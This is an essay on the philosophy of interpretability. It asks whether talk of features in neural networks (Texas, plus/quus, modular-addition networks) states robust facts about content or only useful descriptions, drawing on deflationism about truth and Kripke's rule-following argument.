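# Robust and deflationary content in the internal states of neural networks

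## Internal states, vehicles and content

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, write sentences such as "this direction represents Texas". In doing so they ascribe content, which means they treat some state of a computer system as being about a place, a person, a grammatical category or a fact. Landau and Keren point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that researchers throughout the field ascribe content, usually without any account of what determines it. Philosophers have argued for decades over the same kind of claim about minds and brains. What would have to be the case for the sentence about Texas to be true?

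In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Inside the model they found a group of components that they labelled "Texas" after looking at the texts on which those components were active. When they suppressed a "Dallas" group, activity in the "Texas" group fell, while activity in a group labelled "say a capital" hardly changed. When they then suppressed the "Texas" group and switched on a "California" group, found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They describe the swap as replacing "the model's representation of Texas".

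The researchers measured only causes and effects, namely which texts activate the components and which words the model produces when someone alters them. Perhaps representing Texas consists only in having such causes and effects. Or perhaps they are evidence of a further relation between the components and the state of Texas, which would hold whether or not anyone had looked for it.

### Inside a network

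A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this in successive layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, transforms them, and passes the result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples to improve the predictions. Nobody specifies in advance what the numbers computed between input and output should stand for.

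An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer holds at one token position for one input. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, each position has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. An internal state here means a pattern of such activations at some layer and position.

A vector with a thousand entries is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a direction is a fixed way of moving through that space. Researchers measure how strongly a direction is present in a state by multiplying each entry of the state by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the products. In two dimensions, for example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 in the state (3, 4).

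A feature is a direction, or sometimes a single neuron, to which researchers attach a label such as "Texas". They mostly prefer directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The underlying idea is that an activation vector h is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each α gives the strength of one feature. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others.

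A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations alone. For example, a probe might predict whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If it does well on sentences outside its training data, the activations contain this information, but the network itself might not use it.

A sparse autoencoder finds features without a list of properties to look for. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large dictionary, with as little loss as possible. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate each entry and give it a label. (Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of this tool, with 30 million features, that imitates part of the model's computation.)

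In an intervention, researchers change an internal state partway through a computation and observe the effect on the output. The swap of California for Texas was one example. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes another, in which researchers amplified a component they had labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" in a network, and its output kept returning to the bridge.

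### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries the content, from the content itself, which is what the representation is about. On a paper map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the roads they represent are the content. In a neural network, the candidate vehicles are units, directions in activation space, and patterns of activation. Their contents might be Texas, dog heads, or the plural.

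Researchers use the word "feature" for both vehicles and content. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples from two influential papers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, since weights connect parts of a network. But the same paper describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", and those features are parts of dogs. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues imagined a network in which each neuron fires "only in the presence of a specific visual feature", such as the colour red. Elsewhere they called features directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues still use the word both ways. They define a feature as a "geometric structure" in activation space, but their history of the field describes neurons tracking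 "various linguistic features, such as quotes, line lengths, brackets".

A reader can usually tell from the context which sense a writer has in mind, but switching between the senses conflates two research questions. One is about content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things, and the other is about vehicles, such as whether it does so with single neurons or with directions. A researcher could fully answer the question about vehicles without knowing whether the model represents dogs.

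Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature leaves much about content unsettled. They associate a feature with a concept when its activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of" that concept. Presence and expression differ, since a component may be active because the text is about capitals, or it may push the model towards naming one. Lindsey and colleagues label these cases separately, as "capital" and "say a capital". The definition also does not mention aboutness. It links a feature to its concept by prediction and causal influence, and leaves open whether a further relation underlies them. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

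### Things and facts

The truth condition of a sentence or state is the way the world must be for it to be true. Only a content that presents something as being so can have a truth condition. "Dallas is in Texas" has one, and the sentence is true because the world is that way. A name or a predicate only picks out a thing or a property, so "Texas" is neither true nor false. In discussing knowledge, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *Use and usability* between "all birds fly", which can be assessed as true or false, and a nonsense content like "all blergs floop", which has no truth value.

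*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows David Chalmers in noting that a network's states might represent objects, properties and relations, or might represent whole propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Talk of features tends to hide this difference. The paper lists as an open question how a network could build propositional representations out of the simpler kind.

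*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* discusses one framing in which an activation vector is the plain sum of vectors for separate concepts. Because addition ignores order, the vectors for Dallas, Texas and containment have the same sum whether Texas contains Dallas or Dallas contains Texas. Such a state could therefore be a list of topics without being a claim about them. Networks do seem to have ways to avoid this problem. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report work by Feng and Steinhardt that found language models adding "binding ID" vectors to entities and their attributes. These vectors act as tags that mark which attribute belongs to which entity. A state with truth conditions would need machinery of this sort, but finding the tags does not by itself show that the tagged state presents anything as being the case.

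In the Dallas experiment, activity in the "Dallas" group raises activity in the "Texas" group. Either a stored fact that Dallas is in Texas or a bare association between the two names would explain this one link. The claim that the model represents Texas requires only object-like content. The claim that it represents Dallas as being in Texas requires more, and the claim that it "knows" some statement to be false requires more still, because knowing and believing are attitudes towards a content that can be true. Williams and colleagues give the example that believing a house is on fire is a very different state from intending it to be on fire, though the proposition is the same.

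The line is not perfectly sharp. If a "Texas" feature activates while the model is processing a passage about Oklahoma, one could describe the activity either as a name in the wrong place or as having the false content "this passage is about Texas". Either way, something seems to have gone wrong, and a theory of content has to account for that.

### Getting it wrong

A representation can be wrong and still be a representation, just as a map that puts Dallas in Oklahoma is still a map. Millière and Buckner regard this capacity for error as what separates a representation from a mere causal effect or a reflex. The capacity is hard to explain if the content of a state is whatever causes it. Suppose flies, and occasionally bees, cause a state in a frog's nervous system. The state's content would then be "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee would have made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called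 this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren illustrate it with a horse that, in poor light, triggers the state normally triggered by dogs. They also raise a second difficulty. A dog causes the state by way of a pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina, which are causes of the state too, so a theory of content must explain why the state represents the dog rather than either of these.

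A theory of content therefore needs a standard of correctness that does more than list causes. Many philosophers look for it in function, meaning the job that evolution, learning or a designer has given the state. Given such a standard, researchers can test for error, and Millière and Buckner describe a test that uses grammatical number. Suppose a model reads a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly predicts a plural verb. Researchers apply a probe to the activations to see whether it classifies them as plural. If it does, they shift the state towards the singular, leaving the other information in it unchanged, and check whether the model now predicts the correct verb. A positive result is "defeasible evidence" that the model misrepresented the number of the subject. This interpretation presupposes a standard of correctness, since without one the same result shows only that the state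 helped cause the wrong verb.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one that he had no part in writing. The model declines to answer when the name is unfamiliar. A set of "can't answer" features is active by default, and other features, labelled "known answer" and "known entity", suppress them when the model has relevant information. In the Karpathy case, several of these suppressing features were weakly active. When the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

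Whether the model misrepresented its own knowledge depends on the content of the suppressing features. If that content is "the answer is known", then it did. If it is "this name is familiar", the features were accurate, since Karpathy is well known, and the fault lies in how later stages used them. The interventions fit both descriptions equally well, so something else would have to settle which is correct, if anything does.

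### What different fields mean by "representation"

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "representation" means. Baker and colleagues, who work in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, compared how their fields use the term and found four considerations: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. They sort existing usage into three levels according to which of these a researcher requires.

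At the level of information, a state represents anything it statistically depends on. Machine learning researchers commonly use the term this way when they call the activity of any hidden layer a representation of the input. By the same measure, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The dependence must not be spurious, but chance correlations become harder to exclude as networks grow. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties rises with scale. A state also cannot misrepresent anything at this level. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the view will reach to the left for a cup on the right, but their visual states carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's.

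At the level of usability, the information must bear on the system's goals, or come in a form that later stages could exploit, or both. Neuroscientists who fit linear decoders to brain recordings work at this level, as do researchers who train probes. The retina carries information about which object is in view, but a linear decoder cannot extract it until later processing has rearranged it. Error becomes possible at this level: if a brain area's task is to pick out other people, its response to an electrical outlet that resembles a face is a mistake. But scientists supply the task, and Baker and colleagues grant that nothing at this level settles a dispute between two scientists who describe it differently.

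At the level of use, a state must make a difference to what the system does. Philosophers tend to require this, as do neuroscientists who stimulate or damage tissue and watch behaviour change. Some philosophers add that the state must have been selected for its role. Interpretability researchers have been moving towards the same requirement, and the swap that produced "Sacramento" is evidence that a state makes such a difference. This evidence may still not determine the state's content. Biologists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, responds to small dark moving spots and drives the strike at prey, but they still argue over whether its states mean "frog food" or "small moving object".

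Baker and colleagues also ran an informal poll at a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, asking visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representations and at which level they published. Some said they thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, or thought in terms of usability but published in terms of information. Nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one at which they thought. The sample was small and self-selected, but the answers fit the suspicion that researchers often mean more by "representation" than their reported evidence supports.

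Because so many notions of representation are in use, Baker and colleagues find the question whether brains "really" have representations much less pressing. One can ask instead whether a brain has the structure that a particular theory attributes to it. This is good advice for planning experiments, but it helps less with the Karpathy case, where two people could agree about the whole causal structure and still disagree over what the features were about.

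### Two readings

On a robust reading, "this direction represents Texas" reports a fact about the network. The direction would be about Texas even if no researcher had ever examined it, and the fact that it is about Texas partly explains why the model answers "Austin". A convenient label can therefore be wrong. In the Karpathy case, there is a right answer on this reading about what the suppressing features meant, even if nobody finds it. Anyone who adopts the reading has to explain what makes that answer right.

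On a deflationary reading, the same sentence is a useful way of describing causes and effects. Texts about Texas activate the direction, activity along it pushes the output towards "Austin", and there is no special relation of representing beyond such facts. A label is good if it helps people predict and change what the model does, and two different labels might do so equally well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains a case that suits this reading. Its method describes an activation by the words it makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. When words like "fake" and "fictional" come up during a safety test, the paper refers to the model's "recognition of being in an evaluation". A deflationist can accept all the measurements and treat "recognition" as shorthand for them.

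## Robust and deflationary truth and content

The two readings of "represents" follow a pattern that philosophers worked out in a dispute about the word "true". Both sides of that dispute start from a schema:

'p' is true if and only if p.

Replacing p with an English sentence gives an instance of the schema, such as "'Dallas is in Texas' is true if and only if Dallas is in Texas". The left side mentions a sentence, and the right side uses the same sentence to talk about a city. Hardly anyone rejects the instances, apart from paradoxical cases like "this sentence is false". Alfred Tarski, the logician who devised the schema, treated them as a test that any theory of truth has to pass, but he allowed a theory to say more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), deflationists think there is nothing more of significance to say about truth.

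### What each side makes of the schema

Believers in robust truth think that truth has a nature that explains why the instances hold. On one version, "Dallas is in Texas" is true because "Dallas" refers to a certain city, "Texas" refers to a certain state, and the city is in the state. A theory of reference then has to explain what connects the names to the places, and many philosophers have hoped to find a causal relation. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, supported this programme by comparing reference to valence, the number that governs how a chemical element combines with others. A bare list of every element's valence would leave the laws of combination unexplained, so chemists look for what underlies valence. A list of what each name refers to would be unsatisfying in the same way.

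Paul Horwich rejects the comparison between truth and valence in *Truth* (1998). Laws about valence are discoveries about the world and look like coincidences until someone explains them, whereas people can know the instances of the schema without investigating anything. Horwich argues that every general fact about truth follows from these instances plus facts about other matters, so a hidden nature of truth would have nothing to explain. His theory, minimalism, consists of the instances alone, stated for propositions (what sentences express) rather than for sentences. There are infinitely many instances, so nobody can write the theory in full.

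Deflationists deny that all truths are true for some shared reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political history of Venezuela explains why it is true that Caracas is the country's capital, and the physics of the solar system explains why it is true that the earth revolves around the sun. These two truths have no shared explanation like the common ancestry that explains why two mammals are both mammals.

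Field later moved from some sympathy with Tarski's theory to deflationary accounts of both truth and content, according to *Truth and the Absence of Fact* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The version in *Deflationist Views of Meaning and Content* (1994) applies only to sentences that the speaker understands. Bar-On and Simmons report in *Deflationism* that Field suggests hearing "true" as "true as I understand it". On this reading, someone who calls "aardvarks amble" true is in effect saying that aardvarks amble.

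### Why deflationists keep the word

According to Horwich, even if calling a sentence true adds nothing to it, people need the word "true" when they cannot produce the sentence themselves. Suppose Oscar, an excellent judge of food, says that eels are good, but a friend does not catch the remark. The friend does not know to believe that eels are good, but can still believe that what Oscar said is true. On learning later what the remark was, the friend can infer that eels are good. This use of "true" is called blind endorsement.

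People also need the word "true" to generalise. Suppose Jones trusts Smith about everything. Jones then believes, for example, that if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs. The general form of this belief is "for every p, if Smith says that p, then p". English has pronouns that stand in for names, but none that stands in for a complete sentence, so "if Smith says it, then it" is not grammatical. Adding "is true" makes it grammatical, and the schema ensures that each case is still equivalent to the original claim, such as the one about birds. Logicians use the word in the same way when they say that every sentence of the form "if p, then p" is true.

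### Why deflationary truth explains nothing about a sentence

People often seem to explain things by citing truth. For example, they might say that the theory that nothing goes faster than light works well because it is true. Horwich points out that they could equally say that the theory works well because nothing goes faster than light. The second explanation explains just as much without mentioning truth.

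True beliefs also seem to help people get what they want. Bar-On and Simmons illustrate Horwich's account of this with an example. Bill wants a beer and believes that if he nods, he will get one, so he nods. If his belief is true, it follows by the schema that if he nods, he will get a beer. He nods, so he gets one. The explanation uses truth only to get from "the belief is true" to the conditional about nodding, and otherwise relies on Bill's desire, his belief and the habits of the bar staff.

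*Against Disquotation*, however, argues that the deflationist's usual strategy does not work when psychologists use falsity to explain why someone's behaviour failed. The substitution still looks easy in a single case: a traveller missed the train because she believed it left at nine and it left at eight. But this explanation, like the one about Bill, depends on a belief with a particular content. A deflationist who removes the word "true" from both still has to explain what makes the belief a belief about trains or beer.

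That account cannot appeal to truth conditions without going in a circle. Many philosophers, following Donald Davidson, think that a sentence's truth condition at least partly constitutes its meaning. On this view, "'worms wriggle' is true if and only if worms wriggle" is informative about the quoted sentence, but only to someone who already grasps what truth is. Deflationists use the same instance to explain "true", which requires people to already understand "worms wriggle". Horwich compares trying to do both with solving one equation for two unknowns. Deflationists therefore have to explain meaning in some other way, for example by how people use words.

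Bar-On and Simmons doubt that deflationists can explain meaning without truth conditions. They argue that the meaning of "worms wriggle" and the facts about worms together settle whether the sentence is true. Its meaning must therefore include at least whatever fixes its truth value given the facts, which is a truth condition in a broad sense. A deflationist can agree that anything meaning that worms wriggle is true if worms wriggle, but deny that this is why it means what it does. The argument still shows that a theory explaining meaning by use must describe use in enough detail to settle which facts about the world bear on the sentence's truth.

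The philosopher William Gamester makes a related point about Frank Ramsey, whom many regard as an early deflationist. Ramsey thought that once we have explained what it is to judge or say that something is so, no separate problem of truth remains. This approach moves the difficulty from truth to content.

### From truth to reference and content

Reference has its own schema, one instance of which is that "Texas" refers to a thing if and only if that thing is Texas. Horwich thinks that such instances exhaust the notion of reference, just as instances of the truth schema exhaust the notion of truth. His opponents look for an underlying relation between a word and what it refers to. They often start from an example of Saul Kripke's, in which someone's only belief about Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. Even if an obscure man named Schmidt had made the discovery, the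 speaker's word "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel. This suggests that a causal chain leading back to Gödel fixes the reference, rather than a description in the speaker's head. Horwich replies that nobody has turned this suggestion into a working theory, and that on his view nobody should expect to.

Deflationists about truth can hold different views of content. Horwich thinks that words do have meanings, which consist in basic regularities of use. English speakers, for instance, apply "red" to observably red things and infer "p and q" from "p" together with "q". He denies only that "dog" gets its meaning from some special relation to dogs. Field goes further and replaces truth-conditional meaning with the inferences a state takes part in and what the state indicates, as smoke indicates fire.

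In *Deflationist Cognitive Science* (2024), Sanchez Gomez builds on Field and Egan to apply this kind of replacement to computational psychology. "Representational realists" hold that the best explanations of human behaviour must mention the truth-conditional contents of mental states, while "psychological deflationists" hold that computation and indication are enough. She shows how to replace truth-conditional notions with indication in standard computational explanations, and argues that this undermines the usual argument for realism, which infers that contents are real because the best explanations need them. She then offers realists a different argument, based on research that explains behaviour as a sensible use of limited computing resources. We therefore have to examine particular explanations to find out whether they need truth-conditional content, because a general theory of truth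 will not settle the question.

On another approach, contents exist, but there is little to their nature. *The Deflation of Belief Contents* (Stainton, 1996) describes Stephen Schiffer's proposal that contents are by-products of grammar. English speakers can turn "Anita believes that Chrétien smokes" into "Anita believes the proposition that Chrétien smokes", and on his view there is no more to the nature of propositions than such practices determine. Schiffer says the same of concepts, the constituents of propositions, and Alex Barber worked out a specific version of the idea. Barber counts a proposition as involving the concept *cat* if the word "cat" appears in the sentence that expresses it, and people have the concept if they have a belief or desire about any such proposition. On this account, nobody can argue that Stainton's cat Weeble lacks beliefs about squirrels because she lacks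 the concept *squirrel*, since having those beliefs would be enough to have the concept.

Stainton objects that this puts language and content in the wrong order, since people talk about concepts because concepts exist. The objection is especially strong for networks, where Barber's rule would make a feature involve the concept *Texas* because a researcher had used the word "Texas" to report what the feature does. Deflationists may accept that, but they then need to explain why "Texas" is a better word than "Oklahoma" for what the feature does.

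### An activation vector is not a sentence

Suppose a researcher wants to give a deflationary truth condition for an activation vector v, recorded while a model processes the prompt about Dallas. Substituting v into the schema produces "v is true if and only if v". The right side is a list of numbers, which nobody can assert. The researcher has to replace it with an English sentence, perhaps "Dallas is in Texas", but the schema does not determine which one.

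Deflationists met this problem long ago with foreign languages. An English speaker who knows no Russian might hear that Dmitri is always right and say "what Dmitri says is true". This remark seems clear, but it makes no sense if "true" applies only to sentences that the speaker understands. Field responded by supplementing disquotation, the step from "'p' is true" to "p", with facts about what counts as a good translation into the speaker's language. Dmitri's sentence is then true if a good English translation of it is true.

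Horwich states a similar rule for utterances in general, that if "p" is the correct interpretation of an utterance, then the utterance is true if and only if p. He also applies it to maps. If a map has three dots in a row, labelled A, B and C, its English interpretation is "B is between A and C", so the map is true if and only if B is between A and C. The map is easier to read than a foreign sentence because one dot being between two others stands for one place being between two others, but the reader still has to know which places the dots stand for.

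The rule also applies to the vector v. If the correct interpretation of v is "Dallas is in Texas", then v is true if and only if Dallas is in Texas. The reference schema covers directions that pick out a thing without making a claim. If "Texas" translates such a direction, then the direction refers to Texas. Both conclusions follow immediately, so the only difficulty is establishing that the interpretation or translation is correct.

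This makes the truth condition of a vector v different in kind from that of one's own sentence. McGee's *Two Conceptions of Truth?* describes a disquotational conception, on which the instances of the schema hold merely because of what "true" means. "v is true if and only if Dallas is in Texas" could not hold in that way, because a network with different weights might produce the same numbers while processing a sentence about cheese. A claim about what v means is an empirical claim about one network, and the definition of "true" does not help to test it.

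A deflationist about content cannot justify the translation by saying that v and the English sentence have the same content, because this assumes that v has a content before anyone translates it.

Horwich holds that one expression translates another when both have the same use, which he describes without mentioning truth or reference. For a vector, the nearest equivalent to use is the range of inputs that produce it and its effects on later layers. But English speakers do far more with "Texas". They ask questions with it, point at maps, and correct one another, and Horwich locates the meaning of a word in the practice of a whole community. The causal role of a direction in a network could at best resemble such a practice, and Horwich rules out resemblance as a standard for translation. In a chain of uses that each resemble the next, the last may be quite unlike the first, so contents assigned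 by resemblance would not stay the same along the chain. He requires the same basic use, though he admits that it may be impossible to find out whether two words have it. By that standard, probably no activation vector translates any English sentence.

A deflationist about networks would do better with a looser standard, on which a translation is good if it serves its users' purposes. This standard is reasonable for Dmitri, whose translators can draw on a whole language, on bilingual speakers, and on Dmitri's own objections when they get him wrong. Researchers who label a vector have the texts that produce it and the results of interventions, and these may support more than one label. In the Karpathy case, the interventions fitted both "the answer is known", which was false, and "this name is familiar", which was true. If both translations serve equally well, a deflationist has no further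 question to ask about whether the model misrepresented anything.

Blind endorsement does not avoid the problem. Horwich allows people to call a statement true on trust even when they cannot translate it, so someone could say that whatever v expresses is true. But that presupposes that v expresses something, and it does not indicate what would make v false.

### The positions

In *The Status of Content* (1990), Paul Boghossian defines irrealism about a subject as the view that its central terms do not refer to real properties. For content, these terms include "means" and "represents". An irrealist about content can hold either that people who use these terms are mistaken or that they were never trying to state facts. In *Eliminative Materialism* (1993), Wright describes the second option on the model of Kripke's "sceptical solution", on which there are no facts about content, but talk about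 it has some other role. The table compares these views with their rivals.

| Position | What it makes of "this direction represents Texas" | What its defenders must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Robust realism, reductive | It states a fact, which consists in something non-semantic such as causes or function | Which causes or functions matter, and how the direction can be wrong |
| Robust realism, non-reductive | It states a fact that does not consist in anything non-semantic | How such a fact could affect what the network does, or show up in an experiment |
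| Error theory | It tries to state a fact and is untrue, because nothing has content | Why labels like "Texas" help people predict outputs |
| Non-factualism | It does some other job, such as recommending a way to treat the direction | What the job is, and why the sentence works in arguments as if it stated a fact |
| Fictionalism | It is untrue if taken literally, but acceptable within a useful pretence | Why one pretence works better than another |
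| Deflationism | It is true by the standards for useful description, with no special relation behind it | What makes one description better than its rivals |

Deflationism is the hardest of these positions to keep separate from its neighbours. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, raises this problem for content pragmatism, a close relative of deflationism. Content pragmatists present their view as an alternative to dualism, naturalism and eliminativism (the denial that there are contents), but she thinks it risks collapsing into one of them when pressed. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if talk of representations is only convenient labelling, the original reason for positing them disappears, and one might as well say that some forms of cognition have no content.

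How far these worries apply depends partly on whether truth is robust or deflationary. Suppose a fictionalist and a deflationist agree about every cause and effect in a network, and both still label one of its directions "Texas". If truth is deflationary, anyone who sincerely asserts that the direction represents Texas must also accept that this assertion is true, as the deflationist does. The fictionalist won't call it true, and so seems to need a stricter notion of truth, or of representation, that the assertion fails to meet when taken literally. Boghossian's argument that denying content is incoherent rests on this contrast between robust and deflationary notions.

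### Three views that share a name

Deflationism about truth is the view that there is nothing more to truth than the schema "'p' is true if and only if p". Deflationism about content is the view that ascribing content is a useful way of describing causes and effects. Its best-known defender is Frances Egan, who published *Deflating Mental Representation* in 2025. In debates about AI, people also use "deflationary" for the sceptical view that language models have no minds and so no beliefs or understanding.

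Someone can hold deflationism about truth, deflationism about content, or scepticism about AI minds without holding the others. Horwich is a deflationist about truth who believes in facts about meaning. A deflationist about content might say the same of human brains as she says of networks, and so have no special reason to doubt that language models have minds. Sceptics about AI minds usually think that humans have real beliefs and models don't, which is easiest to say on a robust view of belief. But a sceptic can still accept that a direction in a model robustly represents Texas, since a road map also represents Texas without having a mind.

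## The case against robust content, tested on a network that adds

The best-known argument that there are no facts about content comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke asks what makes it true that a person who writes "+" means addition. He considers every kind of fact that might do so, finds fault with each, and concludes that nobody means anything by any word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, he presents this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and does not endorse it. Networks that do arithmetic are a good test of the argument because researchers can read every weight and have worked out how some of these networks add.

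### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that if she wants to use "+" as she always has, she should say 5. Perhaps, he suggests, she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

All her earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that he is asking which function her sign "+" stood for. He admits that his suggestion that she meant quus is wild, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. She may cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind, and he grants her a perfect memory. In Kripke's account, the sceptic holds that even God could not find the fact by looking into her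 mind.

She might reply that she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can treat "count" as he treated "plus". Perhaps by "count" she meant *quount*, which gives the usual result for small heaps and 5 for larger ones. Any rule she cites to explain "count" will need interpreting too.

A more promising reply is that she means plus because of her dispositions, the answers she would give if asked. She is disposed to say 125, not 5. Kripke's first objection is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in. He defines another function, skaddition, which gives the sum for numbers small enough for her to handle and 5 for all others. Her dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition.

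Kripke also objects that dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose a man answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If he means whatever function his answers fit, then he means some function other than addition and gets every answer right, though we would like to say that he means addition and gets them wrong. His dispositions determine what he will answer, not what he should answer if he means addition. Kripke calls the relation between what someone means and what he answers "normative, not descriptive", and thinks that nearly all objections to the dispositional account come down to this.

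Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, gives this "should" a modest sense. If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word to green things and incorrect to apply it to anything else. According to Littlejohn (2009), in *Content and Justification*, a review of Boghossian's collected papers, he later decided that correctness conditions alone do not make a notion normative. On his later view, content is normative because belief is, in that people ought to believe that 68 + 57 = 125 whatever they want. The modest sense is enough for the sceptic, who needs only the premise that a theory of content must leave room for wrong answers.

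The argument extends easily from rules to mental states. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, only smoking a Bolivar cigar satisfies a desire for one. If no fact settles what accords with a rule, perhaps none settles what accords with a desire. Boghossian argues that the problem affects symbols inside the head as much as words, because they too have conditions of correct use. It also affects a direction labelled "Texas". The sceptic can say that the direction represents "quexas", which is Texas in any text shorter than a million words and Oklahoma in longer ones. If researchers have tried only shorter texts, all their results fit both labels.

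### Kripke on machines

An adding machine seems to escape the problem because it gives its answers without interpreting anything. Kripke discussed this idea in the book and again in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes from a transcript. Speaking for himself this time, he attacked functionalism, one version of which treats mental states as states of a program that the brain runs.

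"The machine" might mean a program or a physical object. A program is a set of instructions in symbols, and the sceptic can reinterpret those symbols just as he reinterpreted "+". A physical machine runs whether or not anyone interprets it, but it is finite. In the lecture Kripke explained that a device with a fixed amount of storage can add but cannot multiply in general, so if brains are like such devices, nothing in them gives the product of every pair of numbers.

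Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that gives the product for numbers below N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. No machine will ever produce an answer that distinguishes nultiplication from multiplication. Physical machines also break down, and Kripke argues that physics has no property of malfunctioning, which Burgess thinks is the crucial point of the lecture. Kripke is replying to the claim that a calculator would give the product of any two numbers if it never malfunctioned. Whether a slipping gear is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is meant to run. In the book, Kripke imagines a designer who planned to make use of the slipping. The designer's intentions settle the matter for an ordinary calculator, but an object that fell from the sky has no designer. Kripke thought that a brain is in the same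 position as that object.

The dispute is easier to see in a simpler device. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued that a small addition to the usual account of physical computation answers Kripke's criticism without circularity. His example, as Ramos-Díaz (2026) retells it in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, is a wire that passes on however many voltage pulses it receives. Stabler says that the wire computes the identity function, which returns every number unchanged, because physical laws guarantee this result if nothing interferes. Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses. It then also fits "quidentity", which returns small numbers unchanged and gives zero for the rest. People on another planet, where quidentity is the standard function, might consider the wire perfect while people on earth consider it limited,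 even though both groups agree about all the physics.

Stabler's description of a mechanism and an obstacle explains more than a single rule with an exception would. Whatever carries three pulses along the wire also carries nine, and something else, perhaps decaying copper, stops the eleventh. Ramos-Díaz replies that physics explains why the pulses stop, but not whether stopping is a mistake. That also seems right, because we can identify both physical causes without knowing which is part of the wire's proper working.

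### A network that adds modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer they had trained to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the network on about 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. At first it memorised the answers to these and did badly on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get the rest right as well.

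In the early phase, the network's answers to the training questions fitted both addition and a quus-like function that agrees with addition on those questions but differs elsewhere. The researchers could tell the two apart by asking the network the remaining questions. They could also look at the weights, where a general method was forming well before the network's score on the remaining questions improved.

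The method uses waves. The network turns a number a into the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, for five different values of k. It does the same for b, and combines the results by way of the identity

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.

It then scores each possible answer c by adding up, over the five values of k, terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

For 100 + 20, the answer 7 makes a + b − c equal 113, so every cosine equals 1. For any other answer, every cosine is less than 1, so the network picks 7.

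Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called the method just described the "clock", because it adds angles, and found networks that use a "pizza" method instead. These networks place the two numbers on a circle and average the two points. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. Correct answers therefore do not show which method a network uses, but researchers can find out by examining its internal states. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm.

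This network accepts only 113 numbers, so researchers can check every sum and rule out a quus-like function that differs from addition modulo 113 only on untested sums. The sceptic can still ask why anyone should say that the network adds modulo 113. Someone could instead interpret it as a machine that adds ordinary whole numbers and gets 6,441 sums right and 6,328 wrong, including 100 + 20, where it gives 7 instead of 120. Nobody interprets it this way, because the researchers chose addition modulo 113 as the task.

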